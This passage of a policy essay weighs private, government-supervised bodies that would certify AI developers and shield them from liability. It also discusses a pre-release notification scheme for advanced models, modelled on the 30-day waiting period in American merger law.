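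His alternative is a set of competing private bodies that the government would authorise and supervise. If a developer chose to meet a body's safety standard, victims could not sue it when customers misused its models. The scheme might bring in expertise faster than a government agency could, but it would also remove one of the losses, L, that now discourage carelessness. Competing bodies might attract developers by asking less of them, so the scheme would depend heavily on how strictly the government supervised them.

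A compromise could follow American merger law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and normally wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless the authorities ask for more information or go to court. An AI developer could submit its test results a month before releasing a model above a set level of capability. The regulator would notice missing tests in time to stop the release, and it could not delay a safe model just by failing to reply. It would need enough specialists to read the results within the month, because otherwise a model nobody had examined would go on sale.
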